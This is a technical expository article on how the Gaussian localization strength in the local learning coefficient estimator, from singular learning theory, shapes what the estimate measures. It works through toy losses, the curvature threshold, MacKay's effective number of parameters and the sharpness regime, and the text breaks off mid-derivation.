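# What a Gaussian localization term makes the learning coefficient estimator measure

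## The learning coefficient and the estimator built on a localized posterior

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes one solution of a neural network's training problem. Many parameter settings near that solution usually perform almost as well, and the LLC is the rate at which their volume shrinks as the standard for "almost" gets stricter. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe built on algebraic geometry. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defined the coefficient for a single setting of a network's trained parameters and proposed a way to estimate it for large networks.

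Researchers mostly use the LLC as a measure of complexity, as described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier (ResNet18) with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, the LLC estimate fell and test accuracy rose. Most of the runs reached zero training loss, so the loss alone could not distinguish them. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the estimate while training a language model with about 3 million parameters. They used its plateaus to divide training into five stages, most of which matched visible changes in what the model had learned. These findings all depend on an estimate with a setting that the LLC's definition lacks, the strength of a Gaussian term that keeps the calculation near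 the trained parameter.

### Losses with flat directions

Write w for the list of a network's d parameters. The training loss is the average, over n training examples, of the negative log probability that the network gives to the correct output:

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i | x_i, w)

The population loss L(w) is the expected value of the same quantity over the data distribution. Squared error and cross-entropy both fit this form. The theory describes L, but with a finite dataset we can compute only L_n.

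In a *regular* model, every minimum w* of the loss is an isolated point at the bottom of a quadratic bowl. Different parameters always give different distributions, and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the distribution responds to each parameter, has no zero eigenvalues. Neural networks are *singular*, meaning that they fail one or both of these conditions. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by u and then by v, and the correct output is always zero. Its squared error is proportional to u²v², which is zero when u = 0 or v = 0, so the minima form two crossing lines. Away from the crossing, the loss is flat along the line and curved across it. At the crossing, every second derivative is zero, although the loss still rises along the diagonals.

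Curvature alone therefore describes such a minimum poorly. Hoogland and colleagues point out that the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) ignore the flat directions. They also note that the Hessian's rank accounts for the number of flat directions, but does not distinguish a direction in which the loss grows like x⁴ from one in which it does not grow at all.

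### The volume law

The LLC measures volume instead. Take a closed ball B around a local minimum w*, small enough that the loss nowhere in B falls below L(w*). Let V(ε) be the volume of the points in B whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As ε goes to 0,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a positive integer. The exponent λ = λ(w*) is the LLC, and m is the multiplicity. With m = 1, halving the tolerance ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify a point to the stricter standard. A low λ means that much of the surrounding space stays usable as the standard tightens.

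Three losses show where the exponent comes from.

Suppose the excess loss is a quadratic bowl in d dimensions, ½(a₁w₁² + … + a_d w_d²), with every a_i positive. The points with excess loss at most ε form an ellipsoid with half-axes √(2ε/a_i), and its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2)/√(a₁⋯a_d). So λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the curvatures a_i affect only the constant c. Every regular minimum of a model with d parameters therefore has an LLC of d/2, however sharp or wide it is.

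For the quartic x⁴, the points where x⁴ < ε satisfy |x| < ε^(1/4). This interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. More generally, x^(2k) gives λ = 1/(2k), and a flat direction adds nothing to λ.

*The crossing, u²v².* Work on the square where u and v lie between −1 and 1 (the shape of the neighbourhood changes constants only). The condition is |uv| < √ε. Where |u| is below √ε, every v qualifies; beyond that, |v| must stay below √ε/|u|. Integrating gives an area of

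V(ε) = 4√ε + 2√ε (−log ε)

The term with the logarithm dominates as ε shrinks, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Near a point on one of the lines away from the crossing, such as (1, 0), the loss is approximately v², so the LLC is also 1/2 but m = 1. The singularity at the crossing therefore changes the multiplicity but not the exponent.

Algebraic geometers call this exponent the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). For any analytic loss, a theorem of Hironaka provides a change of coordinates that turns the excess loss into a product of powers u₁^(2k₁)⋯u_d^(2k_d) and multiplies the volume element by |u₁^(h₁)⋯u_d^(h_d)|. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) gives the exponent as the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m as the number of coordinates that attain it. The loss u²v² already has this form, and both coordinates give 1/2. For the quadratic bowl, the substitution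 w₁ = u₁, w_j = u₁u_j gives the loss a factor of u₁² and the volume element a factor of u₁^(d−1), so the exponent is again d/2.

*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) lists two rules that simplify finding the exponent λ when a loss splits into parts with separate parameters. If the loss is the sum of the parts, λ is the sum of their exponents, and if it is their product, λ is the smallest of their exponents. So x⁴ + u²v² has λ = 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4.

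The RLCT of a region is the smallest RLCT at any of its lowest-loss points, so the size of the ball matters. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ looks like w₁² near the point (0, 1), so the LLC there is 1/2, and a ball around that point with radius below 1 gives the same value. A larger ball reaches the line w₂ = 0, where the exponent is 1/4, and the volume of low-loss points in the ball then shrinks at that slower rate as the loss threshold falls. Hoogland and colleagues therefore require w* to be at least as degenerate as every other minimum in its ball.

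A smooth, invertible change of parameters can change curvature and c, but Lau and colleagues prove that it cannot change m or the exponent λ. This is because it stretches volumes by factors that stay between two positive constants.

### From volume to free energy

Nobody can measure the volume of a thin, curved set in a million dimensions directly. The way around this goes through Bayesian statistics, where the free energy of a region W is

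F_n(W) = −log ∫_W exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw

with φ a prior density over parameters. A region with low free energy holds much of the posterior probability. Watanabe's expansion, in the local form that Lau and colleagues use, is

F_n = n L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

The λ log n term follows from the volume law. If the volume of points with excess loss below t grows like t^λ, then the integral behaves like ∫ exp(−nt) t^(λ−1) dt, which is proportional to n^(−λ), and minus its logarithm is λ log n. For a regular model this is (d/2) log n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion. At small n, the posterior may concentrate near a minimum with higher loss but lower λ. The loss term grows in proportion to n and the λ term only with log n, so with enough data the posterior shifts to a minimum with lower loss and higher λ.

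Computing the free energy still means integrating over the region. Watanabe showed in the 2012 paper that an average can replace the integral. Put an inverse temperature β into the posterior, so that its density is proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w))φ(w), and let F_n(β) be minus the log of the normalizing integral. The derivative of F_n(β) with respect to β is the posterior mean of nL_n at that temperature. Since F_n(0) = 0, the mean value theorem gives a β between 0 and 1 at which this mean equals the free energy exactly. Watanabe proved that there is only one such β and that it approaches 1/log n as n grows. His main theorem covers β = β₀/log n for any positive constant β₀ and gives

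mean of n L_n = n L_n(w*) + λ log n/β₀ + U_n √(λ log n/(2β₀)) + O(1)

where U_n is a random quantity with mean zero. Subtract nL_n(w*), multiply by β, and λ is left, with an error that fades like 1/√(log n). That is slow. With β₀ = 1, a million samples and λ = 100, the random term can have a standard deviation of almost 2, and this bound assumes that the model can represent the true distribution exactly.

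The mean excess loss determines the exponent λ. If we ignore the difference between L_n and L, the excess loss t under the tempered posterior has a density proportional to t^(λ−1) exp(−nβt), which is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying this mean by nβ gives λ, to which each quadratic direction contributes 1/2 and the quartic contributes 1/4. For u²v², the logarithm in the volume law makes this value fall below 1/2 by an amount of order 1/log(nβ). Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, tests estimators on u² and u²v² and notes that even at nβ = 10,000 the practical target for u²v² lies below its limit.

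The gap between training and population loss, ignored above, multiplies the integrand by a random factor exp(√(βt) ξ), where ξ is a noise term and t is now the excess loss times nβ. This factor goes to 1 as β goes to zero. But nβ must also go to infinity, because the volume law holds only near the minimum of the loss. Setting β = 1/log n meets both conditions as n grows. The multiplier on the loss is then nβ = n/log n, which is about 72,000 for a million samples.

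Later work often uses other values of β. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, explain that the sampling algorithm behaves better at other temperatures, and they justify the change with Watanabe's theorem, which allows β₀ ≠ 1. This justification holds in the limit of large n with β₀ fixed. It is weaker for a single dataset, since any β equals β₀/log n for some β₀. Setting nβ = 100 with a million samples means β₀ ≈ 0.0014, and whether the volume law holds at that temperature depends on the loss.

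### The localized posterior and the estimate

Watanabe's theorem applies to a whole parameter space and returns the smallest exponent among its best points. To get λ(w*) for one trained network, the average has to stay near w*. The literal approach would restrict the posterior to the ball in the definition, but sampling inside a hard boundary is awkward in high dimensions. Lau and colleagues drop the boundary and use a Gaussian prior centred on w*. This gives the localized posterior

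p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

and the LLC estimate

λ̂(w*) = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*))

where E is the mean under the localized posterior. The number γ is the localization strength. On its own the Gaussian would let each coordinate spread by γ^(−1/2), the localization width; γ = 100 gives 0.1. The original version fixes β at 1/log n, and later statements, such as the one in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), leave n, β and γ all free. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to small gradient steps, draws approximate samples from the localized posterior, and the mean loss along its path stands in for E.

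In practice w* is the point where training stopped, so the same data are used to choose w* and to evaluate it. Lau and colleagues checked this on deep linear networks, whose true coefficients are known, and saw no harm from reusing the data. The formula also returns a number at points that are not minima, where the definition does not apply. Hoogland and colleagues use it there and report stable estimates throughout training as long as γ is large enough.

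*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) gives the usual working rule for choosing the strength of the Gaussian term, which is that the sampled region should be wide enough to capture the volume of the minimum and narrow enough to leave out its neighbours. The rule does not give a number, and people try a very wide range of strengths. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) covers 0.01 to 1,000,000 in a calibration on deep linear networks. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which measures local volume by a different method, calls the Gaussian an "ad-hoc localizing term".

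### A warning about notation

Lau and colleagues use γ for both the radius of the ball B_γ(w*) and the strength of the Gaussian, and Chen and Murfet do the same. A larger radius admits more of the landscape, while a larger strength admits less. From here on, γ always means the strength, and r means a ball's radius.

Other papers describe the Gaussian by its width. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which already uses γ for a parameter of the loss, gives the Gaussian variance σ², so the strength is 1/σ². Cai uses a radius h, with strength 1/h², and writes t for nβ. Increasing the localization parameter therefore weakens localization in these papers, but strengthens it in papers where the parameter is the strength itself.

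The notation is easy to convert, but the definition and the estimate are constructed differently. The definition uses a ball with a sharp boundary and lets the tolerance go to zero. The estimate uses a Gaussian, which gives every point some weight, at a chosen finite nβ. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the two agree under conditions on γ that they leave open. The question is then what the estimate measures for a given loss and γ.

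## The hard-ball definition and the Gaussian that stands in for it

The free energy expansion behind the LLC has a proof for the ball, not for the Gaussian. For a closed ball B of radius r around w*, it reads

F_n(B) = n L_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

where O(1) is a random term that stays bounded as n grows. Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023), in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, reach this formula in two steps. (That was the first version of the paper that defined the LLC; Lau and colleagues revised it under its present title in September 2024.) They divide the prior by its total mass inside the ball, so that the ball becomes the whole parameter space of a smaller model. They then apply Watanabe's free energy theorem, which *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) restates, to that model. Rescaling the prior shifts the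 free energy by the logarithm of the prior mass in the ball, and this does not depend on n.

A simple case shows where the radius r enters. Suppose the minima near w* form a smooth surface of dimension k, and the loss curves upward in the other d − k directions. The Morse–Bott lemma then gives coordinates in which the excess loss is y₁² + … + y_{d−k}². Integrating exp(−nyᵢ²) over each yᵢ gives a factor proportional to n^(−1/2). The flat directions give a factor proportional to r^k, their volume inside the ball. The negative logarithm of the product is ((d − k)/2) log n − k log r, plus a constant.

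The radius therefore leaves the coefficient of log n alone and changes only the O(1) term, but that term can still be large. With a million parameters, half of them flat, and a million samples, λ log n is about 3.5 million, and doubling the radius changes the free energy by 500,000 × log 2, or about 350,000. This matters when the formula is used to compare basins. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) compare a memorizing and a generalizing solution of the same task by multiplying the difference in their λ by log n. That is the leading term as n grows, but they apply it to a single fixed dataset, where the constants may matter as much.

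The LLC estimate is the slope of F_n(β) − nβL_n(w*) against log β, because the mean of nL_n is the derivative of the free energy F_n(β) with respect to β. Terms that do not depend on β, such as k log r, therefore do not affect the estimate.

### What the theorem assumes

The formula needs three assumptions about the ball:

- L(w*) ≤ L(P) for every point P in B, so w* is a minimum on the ball.
- λ(w*) ≤ λ(P) for every P in B with L(P) = L(w*), so w* is at least as degenerate as any equally good point there.
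- The model has relative finite variance on B, which limits how much its log-likelihood can fluctuate from one data point to the next.

All three conditions concern the population loss and the data distribution, so nobody can check them directly for a trained network. Making the ball smaller never breaks any of them, but the posterior then needs more data before it fits inside the ball and the formula becomes accurate.

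A local minimum w* is by definition a minimum on some small ball. The assumption about degeneracy also holds on a small enough ball. Shrinking a ball can only remove low-loss volume, so the exponent with which that volume vanishes stays the same or rises as r falls. Hironaka's change of coordinates covers a closed ball with finitely many coordinate patches, and each patch contributes finitely many candidate values (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), so the exponent must stop rising at some radius. The value it reaches there is λ(w*). If P is any other point inside a ball of that radius with L(P) = L(w*), a tiny ball around P lies inside the larger ball and contains no more low-loss volume than it does, so λ(P) is at least λ(w*).

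How small is small enough depends on the loss. Lau, Murfet and Wei use the example

K(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ − 1)² (w₁² + w₂²)⁴

which is zero on the line w₁ = 1 and at the origin. On the line the exponent is 1/2. Near the origin K grows like the eighth power of the distance, so the area where K < ε is proportional to ε^(2/8) and the exponent is 1/4. A ball around the point (1, 0.3) satisfies the assumption until its radius reaches 1.04. At that radius it takes in the origin, and beyond it the free energy of the ball grows like ¼ log n instead of ½ log n. A ball around the origin satisfies the assumption at any radius, because no other minimum is more degenerate.

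The assumption determines λ but not the multiplicity m. On the loss u²v², the point (1, 0) and the crossing at the origin have the same λ but different multiplicities. A ball of radius 1.5 around (1, 0) satisfies the assumption, but it contains the origin, so its volume law has m = 2. The m in the formula is therefore a property of the ball, and it equals m(w*) only when the ball is small enough.

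For one data point, let f be its log probability under w* minus its log probability under w. The mean of f over the data distribution is the excess loss, L(w) − L(w*). Relative finite variance holds if, for some constant c and every w in the ball, the mean of f² is at most c times the mean of f. It fails when a point in the ball has the same population loss as w* but gives different predictions, because f then has mean zero and positive variance. The values of nL_n at that point and at w* differ by a random amount of order √n. This is far more than λ log n, so the posterior would concentrate around whichever point fits the sample better.

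If w* reproduces the true distribution exactly, relative finite variance holds near it. The mean of exp(−f) is then exactly 1, so the mean of f equals the mean of f + exp(−f) − 1, and this expression is close to f²/2 when f is small. Networks trained on images or text do not reproduce the true distribution. Lau and colleagues assume relative finite variance without assuming that the model can represent the truth, and they consider even this weaker condition doubtful for real data.

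The prior must also be positive at w*, because the exponent changes if it vanishes there. For u²v², the exponent is 1/2 with a flat prior but 1 with a prior proportional to |uv|. The 2023 version tests its sampler on several losses of this kind. A prior that is positive at w* contributes only to the O(1) term. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* proves a similar formula for reinforcement learning, with regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) in place of the log loss. The formula holds on a "sufficiently small" neighbourhood, and the paper notes that the prior's constant can matter a lot when n is low. Multiplying the posterior by a Gaussian inside the ball does not change the exponent either, because a Gaussian is positive everywhere.

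### Replacing the ball

The 2023 version introduces the Gaussian as "a surrogate for enforcing the domain of integration". It defines a second free energy,

F_n(w*, γ) = −log ∫ exp(−n L_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²) dw

and treats this as a proxy for F_n(B). The authors give no argument for the substitution. They take the formula for the ball, put the Gaussian free energy on its left side, discard everything smaller than log n, and solve for λ. Watanabe's tempered average then replaces the free energy, which gives the estimate λ̂.

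This Gaussian-weighted integral is older than the LLC. Chaudhari and colleagues used it in Entropy-SGD, an optimizer described in a 2019 journal article. They call the logarithm of the integral the *local entropy*, and the optimizer searches for parameters where it is high, meaning that a wide region around them has low loss. The strength γ determines how wide a low-loss region has to be to count. Entropy-SGD has no ball for the Gaussian to approximate, and it takes no limit.

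Lau, Murfet and Wei used this connection to test the estimator. They trained a network with 1.9 million parameters on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, 80 times with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and 80 times with Entropy-SGD. They expected lower LLC estimates from Entropy-SGD because its objective is F_n(w*, γ). The estimates were lower, though they were around 1,000 for both optimizers. This shows that the estimate responds to the kind of width that Entropy-SGD seeks. It is weak evidence that the estimate tracks λ(w*), because the same integral defines both the optimizer's objective and the distribution that the estimator samples from. A measure of Gaussian-weighted width with no connection to the exponent would probably have given the same ordering.

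### The conjecture and its conditions

In an appendix to the 2024 revision, Lau and colleagues write λ̃ for the coefficient of log n in the Gaussian free energy. They conjecture that, under some conditions on γ that they do not state, λ̃ = λ(w*), meaning that the ball and the Gaussian give the same coefficient.

A proof that λ̃ = λ(w*) for a fixed γ could split the integral at the edge of a small ball. Inside the ball, the Gaussian is a smooth positive weight like any other prior, so the ball theorem gives the coefficient λ(w*). The proof would then need to show that the part of the integral outside the ball does not grow relative to the part inside.

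Watanabe's theorem covers the case where the parameter space is bounded, no point in it has a lower loss than w*, and no point with the same loss is more degenerate. The Gaussian is then just a prior on that space and, given the theorem's other assumptions, λ̃ = λ(w*) for every fixed γ.

If some distant point has a lower loss than w*, or the same loss and a lower exponent, a fixed γ fails once n is large enough, and the conditions would have to say how γ grows with n. If the loss is the same and the exponent is lower, the point's contribution grows relative to that of w* by a power of n. A γ equal to a large enough multiple of log n cancels this growth and is still tiny compared with n. If the loss is strictly lower, the relative contribution grows exponentially in n. Only a γ that grows in proportion to n can cancel this, and a Gaussian that strong also confines the directions that the loss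 leaves flat, so λ̃ changes. This suggests that the conjecture can hold exactly at a degenerate minimum only if no point elsewhere has a strictly lower loss. Many minima of a network will not meet this condition, although the estimate might still be close to λ(w*) over some range of n.

Cai states conditions on the posterior, but not on γ, for reading the result as an RLCT. The point w* must be stationary, the posterior must stay concentrated in the intended region as nβ goes to infinity, and the usual assumptions of singular learning theory must hold. The concentration condition is close to the one that comes from splitting the integral, but it does not tell a user which γ will satisfy it. Without concentration, Cai treats the result as a quantity that depends on the width of the Gaussian. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), which estimates the LLC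 of networks trained to solve differential equations, also replaces the ball with a Gaussian and says only that the Gaussian version approximates the local free energy "depending on the choice γ". Both 2026 papers therefore assume the link between the ball and the Gaussian.

### A wall and a tail

The hard ball gives every point outside it probability zero, however low the loss there. The Gaussian multiplies the probability at distance D from the center by exp(−γD²/2), which a low enough loss can offset.

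If w* has the lowest loss in a ball, the mean loss over the ball cannot be below L(w*), so the estimate cannot be negative. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* draws the same conclusion for the Gaussian version, reasoning that w* is a local minimum of L_n. That does not follow, because the Gaussian posterior also covers points outside the basin, where the loss may be lower. Negative estimates do occur in practice. Lau, Murfet and Wei list them among the known failures and attribute them either to w* not being a local minimum or to the sampler moving into a region of lower loss.

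The two-part example K above shows how little a weak Gaussian excludes. The test used γ = 0.2. At the origin, which is 1.04 away from the point (1, 0.3), the Gaussian factor is exp(−0.109), or 0.90, so the Gaussian lowered the density at this more degenerate minimum by only a tenth. The estimates for the two points still averaged close to the true values of 1/2 and 1/4, so something other than the Gaussian must have kept the sampler near the line.

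To compare the two shapes in general, we can match their variances. A point drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball of radius r has variance r²/(d + 2) in each coordinate, and the Gaussian on its own has variance 1/γ. These are equal when

r = √((d + 2)/γ)

For a million parameters and γ = 1, the Gaussian's samples lie about 1,000 from the centre, even though each coordinate typically moves by only 1. The 2023 version uses one symbol for both the ball's radius and the Gaussian's strength, so taken literally it would pair this Gaussian with a ball of radius 1.

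In high dimension the match is close because both distributions put nearly all of their mass at almost the same distance from w*. The volume of a ball grows like the d-th power of its radius, so half the volume of a million-dimensional ball of radius 1,000 lies within 0.0007 of its surface. Samples from the matched Gaussian lie at an average distance of about 1,000 from the centre, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Almost half of the Gaussian's mass falls outside the ball, but very little of it is more than 3 units outside. In two dimensions the match is looser. With γ = 1 the matched radius is 2, and 14% of the Gaussian's mass lies beyond it, spread over a wide area.

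Matching by variance also gives the size of the neighbourhood in published settings. Lau and colleagues used all of the following values.

| Model | Parameters | γ | Width per coordinate | Matched radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter loss K | 2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Deep linear network, small | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| MNIST network | 1,863,690 | 100 | 0.1 | 137 |
| Deep linear network, large | 100 million | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |

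The same γ therefore describes a much larger neighbourhood in a larger model, and keeping the radius constant would require γ to grow in proportion to the number of parameters. These radii are also large compared with the networks' weights. With PyTorch's default initialization, the MNIST network would start training with a weight vector of length about 26, a fifth of the matched radius. The deep linear networks had weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the rank of some matrices was then lowered. In networks where no rank was lowered, w* is about √d from the zero vector, the same as the matched radius at γ = 1.

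So the ball that corresponds to a typical γ is very different from the theorem's "small enough" ball, which for K had to have a radius below 1.04. In that example, γ would have to be 3.7 to match a ball that stops just short of the origin. Even then, the Gaussian's density at the origin would be 14% of its density at the centre, before accounting for the loss.

The ball and the Gaussian no longer match once the loss is included, because the ball limits the total distance from w*, while the Gaussian acts on each coordinate independently. With a million parameters and γ = 1, for example, the matched radius is 1,000. Suppose the loss holds all but 10,000 directions almost still. Under the Gaussian, each flat coordinate still spreads by 1, so samples lie about 100 from w*. Inside the ball, samples lie about 1,000 from w*, and each flat coordinate spreads by about 10. To match the Gaussian on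 this loss, the ball would need a radius of about 100. The radius that corresponds to a given γ therefore depends on how many directions the loss leaves free, which is a large part of what the LLC is supposed to measure.

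## What localization strength does inside a single basin

The LLC estimate can differ from λ(w*) even when no other basin lies within reach of the Gaussian, the sampler is perfect, and the training loss equals the population loss. This happens because the Gaussian pulls the samples toward w*. For a few simple losses, we can calculate the difference.

### Quadratic losses and the curvature threshold

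Write x for the displacement w − w*, and take the quadratic bowl with excess loss ½(a₁x₁² + … + a_d x_d²), where some of the curvatures a_i may now be zero. The localized posterior is a product of independent Gaussians, one per coordinate. Coordinate i has a density proportional to exp(−½(nβa_i + γ)x_i²), so its variance is 1/(nβa_i + γ) and its mean excess loss is ½a_i/(nβa_i + γ). Adding these up and multiplying by nβ gives

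λ̂ = ½ Σ nβa_i/(nβa_i + γ) = ½ Σ a_i/(a_i + τ), with τ = γ/(nβ)

Each direction with non-zero curvature a_i contributes ½ to the true coefficient, however small a_i is. The estimate replaces each ½ with a fraction of it that depends on how a_i compares with the curvature threshold τ. A direction contributes 0.45 at ten times the threshold, 0.25 at the threshold, and 0.045 at a tenth of it. A flat direction correctly contributes nothing for any γ. On a quadratic loss, the Gaussian can therefore only lower the estimate.

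For example, take three directions with curvatures 1, 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶, and set nβ = 100. The true value is 1.5.

| γ | Threshold τ | From a = 1 | From a = 10⁻³ | From a = 10⁻⁶ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 10⁻² | 0.495 | 0.045 | 0.00005 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.005 | 0.96 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 1.50 |

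Measuring the last direction correctly requires a Gaussian of width 1,000, which lets the samples spread about 100 units from w* along that direction. No real network's loss stays quadratic over such a distance. More data helps only slowly. Even at nβ = 72,000, γ = 1 gives an estimate of only 1.03.

The estimate can barely change over a range of γ and still be far from the true value. In this example, it stays within about 0.04 of 1.0 as γ goes from 0.001 to 0.01, but the true value is 1.5. The estimate is stable there because no curvature lies near the threshold. If the curvatures were instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with N in each factor of ten, every tenfold increase in γ would lower the estimate by about N/2, and the estimate would have no stable range.

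On a quadratic loss, the estimate depends on γ and nβ only through the ratio γ/nβ. Multiplying both by 100 shrinks the spread of the samples by a factor of 10 but doesn't change the estimate. If γ stays fixed while nβ goes to infinity, the ratio goes to zero and the estimate converges to the LLC. If γ grows in proportion to nβ, the ratio stays constant and the estimate stays below the LLC no matter how much data there is.

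Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 for both deep linear networks and ResNet18. The linear networks had synthetic datasets of 100,000 to a million points, which puts the threshold between about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. For ResNet18, with 50,000 training images, it was about 2 × 10⁻⁴. The inputs to the linear networks were uniform between −10 and 10, so in a one-layer network with half the squared error as its loss, each weight would have a curvature of about 33, more than five orders of magnitude above the threshold. Extra layers multiply the curvature by products of other weights, so some directions will be much flatter, but the curvature can fall a long way and still exceed the threshold. We have no similar reason to expect curvatures far above the threshold in a network trained on images.

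Whether the shortfall matters depends on what the estimate is for. Moving one unit in the direction with curvature 10⁻⁶ raises the loss by only 5 × 10⁻⁷, so for most purposes that direction is flat. An estimate that leaves it out may well be more useful than one that includes it, but it is then a count of directions at a chosen scale, which depends partly on γ.

### MacKay's effective number of parameters

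Without the factor of ½, the sum above is a standard quantity in Bayesian statistics. David MacKay used it in *Bayesian interpolation* (1992), which fits curves to noisy data and has to decide how strongly to penalize large coefficients. If λ_i are the curvatures of the data-fit term and α is the strength of a Gaussian prior, the effective number of parameters is

Σ λ_i/(λ_i + α)

A coefficient counts fully if the data determine it much more tightly than the prior does, and hardly at all if the prior determines it much more tightly than the data do. MacKay credits the framework to Gull and Skilling. In a paper on neural networks from the same period, MacKay proposed the same quantity as a measure of how many parameters the data determine. With λ_i = nβa_i and α = γ, the LLC estimate on a quadratic loss is half of this quantity.

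MacKay's Gaussian penalizes distance from zero rather than from w*, and the data help to set its strength. His calculation also uses β = 1, while the estimator uses β = 1/log n. With a million samples, this divides the weight of the data by 13.8, so the curvature below which a given Gaussian rules out a direction is 13.8 times higher than at β = 1.

*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) applies the effective number to modern networks. It computes only the leading eigenvalues of the Hessian, on the grounds that most of the rest are close to zero and add little to the sum. The more of them there are, the closer to zero they need to be for this to hold. If a million directions each have a curvature equal to 1% of the threshold, each adds only about 0.005 to the LLC estimate, but together they add about 5,000. This sum is almost proportional to 1/γ, so even a small change in γ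 would noticeably change the estimate.

### Strong localization and sharpness

When γ is much larger than nβ times the largest curvature, the a_i in the denominators stop mattering and the formula becomes

λ̂ ≈ nβ · tr(H)/(2γ)

where tr(H), the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of the curvatures. In this regime the estimate no longer counts directions. It measures sharpness, and a single steep direction can outweigh thousands of gentle ones. Doubling γ halves the estimate, so its absolute size says little about λ(w*).

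Lau and colleagues note that their estimator resembles flatness measures from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds test error using the average rise in loss when random noise perturbs the weights. For Gaussian noise of variance σ², that rise is about ½σ²tr(H). They argue that the localized posterior improves on Gaussian noise because it follows the shape of the loss, which is far from Gaussian around a degenerate minimum. This advantage shrinks as γ grows. When γ is large enough, the localized posterior is effectively Gaussian with variance 1/γ, and the two measures agree up to the factor nβ.

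Unlike λ(w*), sharpness depends on how we parameterize the network. Suppose a network computes uv with loss ½(uv − 1)². It computes the same function at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), and both points lie on a curve of minima where the LLC is ½. The curvature across the curve is u² + v², which is 2 at the first point and 100 at the second. In the quadratic approximation with nβ = 100, a weak Gaussian gives estimates near ½ at both points. With γ = 100 the estimates are 0.33 and 0.50, and as γ grows further their ratio approaches 50. Lau and colleagues cite this kind of rescaling as a reason to distrust measures based on the Hessian, but their own estimator has the same problem when γ is large.

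They do warn that an overly strong Gaussian can "overwhelm the gradient signal coming from the log-likelihood". In the quadratic case, the sampler's drift along direction i is −nβa_i x_i from the loss plus −γx_i from the Gaussian, and the Gaussian's part is larger in exactly the directions below the threshold. For troublesome cases they suggest keeping γ between 1 and 10. The quadratic formula gives no reason to prefer that range, since the same γ can be weak for one dataset and strong for another.

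### Reading the shortfall from the samples

The distance between the samples and w* tells us how much the Gaussian is holding them back. Write K(x) for the excess loss and p for the localized posterior. Because p vanishes far from w*, the derivative of x_i p with respect to x_i integrates to zero. Summing over the d coordinates and expanding gives

d = nβ E[x·∇K] + γ E‖x‖²

This holds for any loss. Now suppose K is homogeneous of degree 2k about w*, meaning that K(sx) = s^(2k) K(x) for every s > 0. Euler's theorem then gives x·∇K = 2kK, so the first term on the right is 2k times the LLC estimate, and

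λ̂(w*) = (d − γ E‖w − w*‖²)/(2k)

If w* is the only minimum of such a loss, λ(w*) is d/(2k), and the estimate falls short of it by exactly γE‖w − w*‖²/(2k). In the three-direction example with γ = 1, the mean squared displacement is 1.919, so the estimate is (3 − 1.919)/2 = 0.54, as before.

A flat coordinate contributes exactly 1 to γE‖x‖², because only the Gaussian limits it. The LLC does not count that coordinate, so its 1 is not part of the shortfall. The coordinate with curvature 10⁻⁶ contributes 0.9999 at γ = 1. The displacement therefore shows how many directions the loss constrains, but it cannot distinguish a flat direction from one whose curvature is nonzero but well below the threshold. Telling them apart requires lowering γ.

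In a large network, the loss may change the displacement very little. Cai measured the displacement in networks of about 100,000 parameters trained on MNIST and found that it stayed within about 1% of what the Gaussian alone would give. One of the LLC estimates for the fully trained networks was 373. If the loss were quadratic, it would reduce the mean squared displacement by only 0.7% for an estimate of this size. Measuring the displacement is a useful check that most directions are loose, but the measurement would have to be very precise to give the LLC estimate.

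The variance of the loss gives another reading. Cai uses an alternative estimate of the LLC that Toru Imai proposed in 2019, which is (nβ)² times the variance of the loss under the posterior. Call it V. It needs no value for L(w*), and it also converges to λ in Watanabe's setting. On a quadratic loss it squares each fraction:

V = ½ Σ (a_i/(a_i + τ))²

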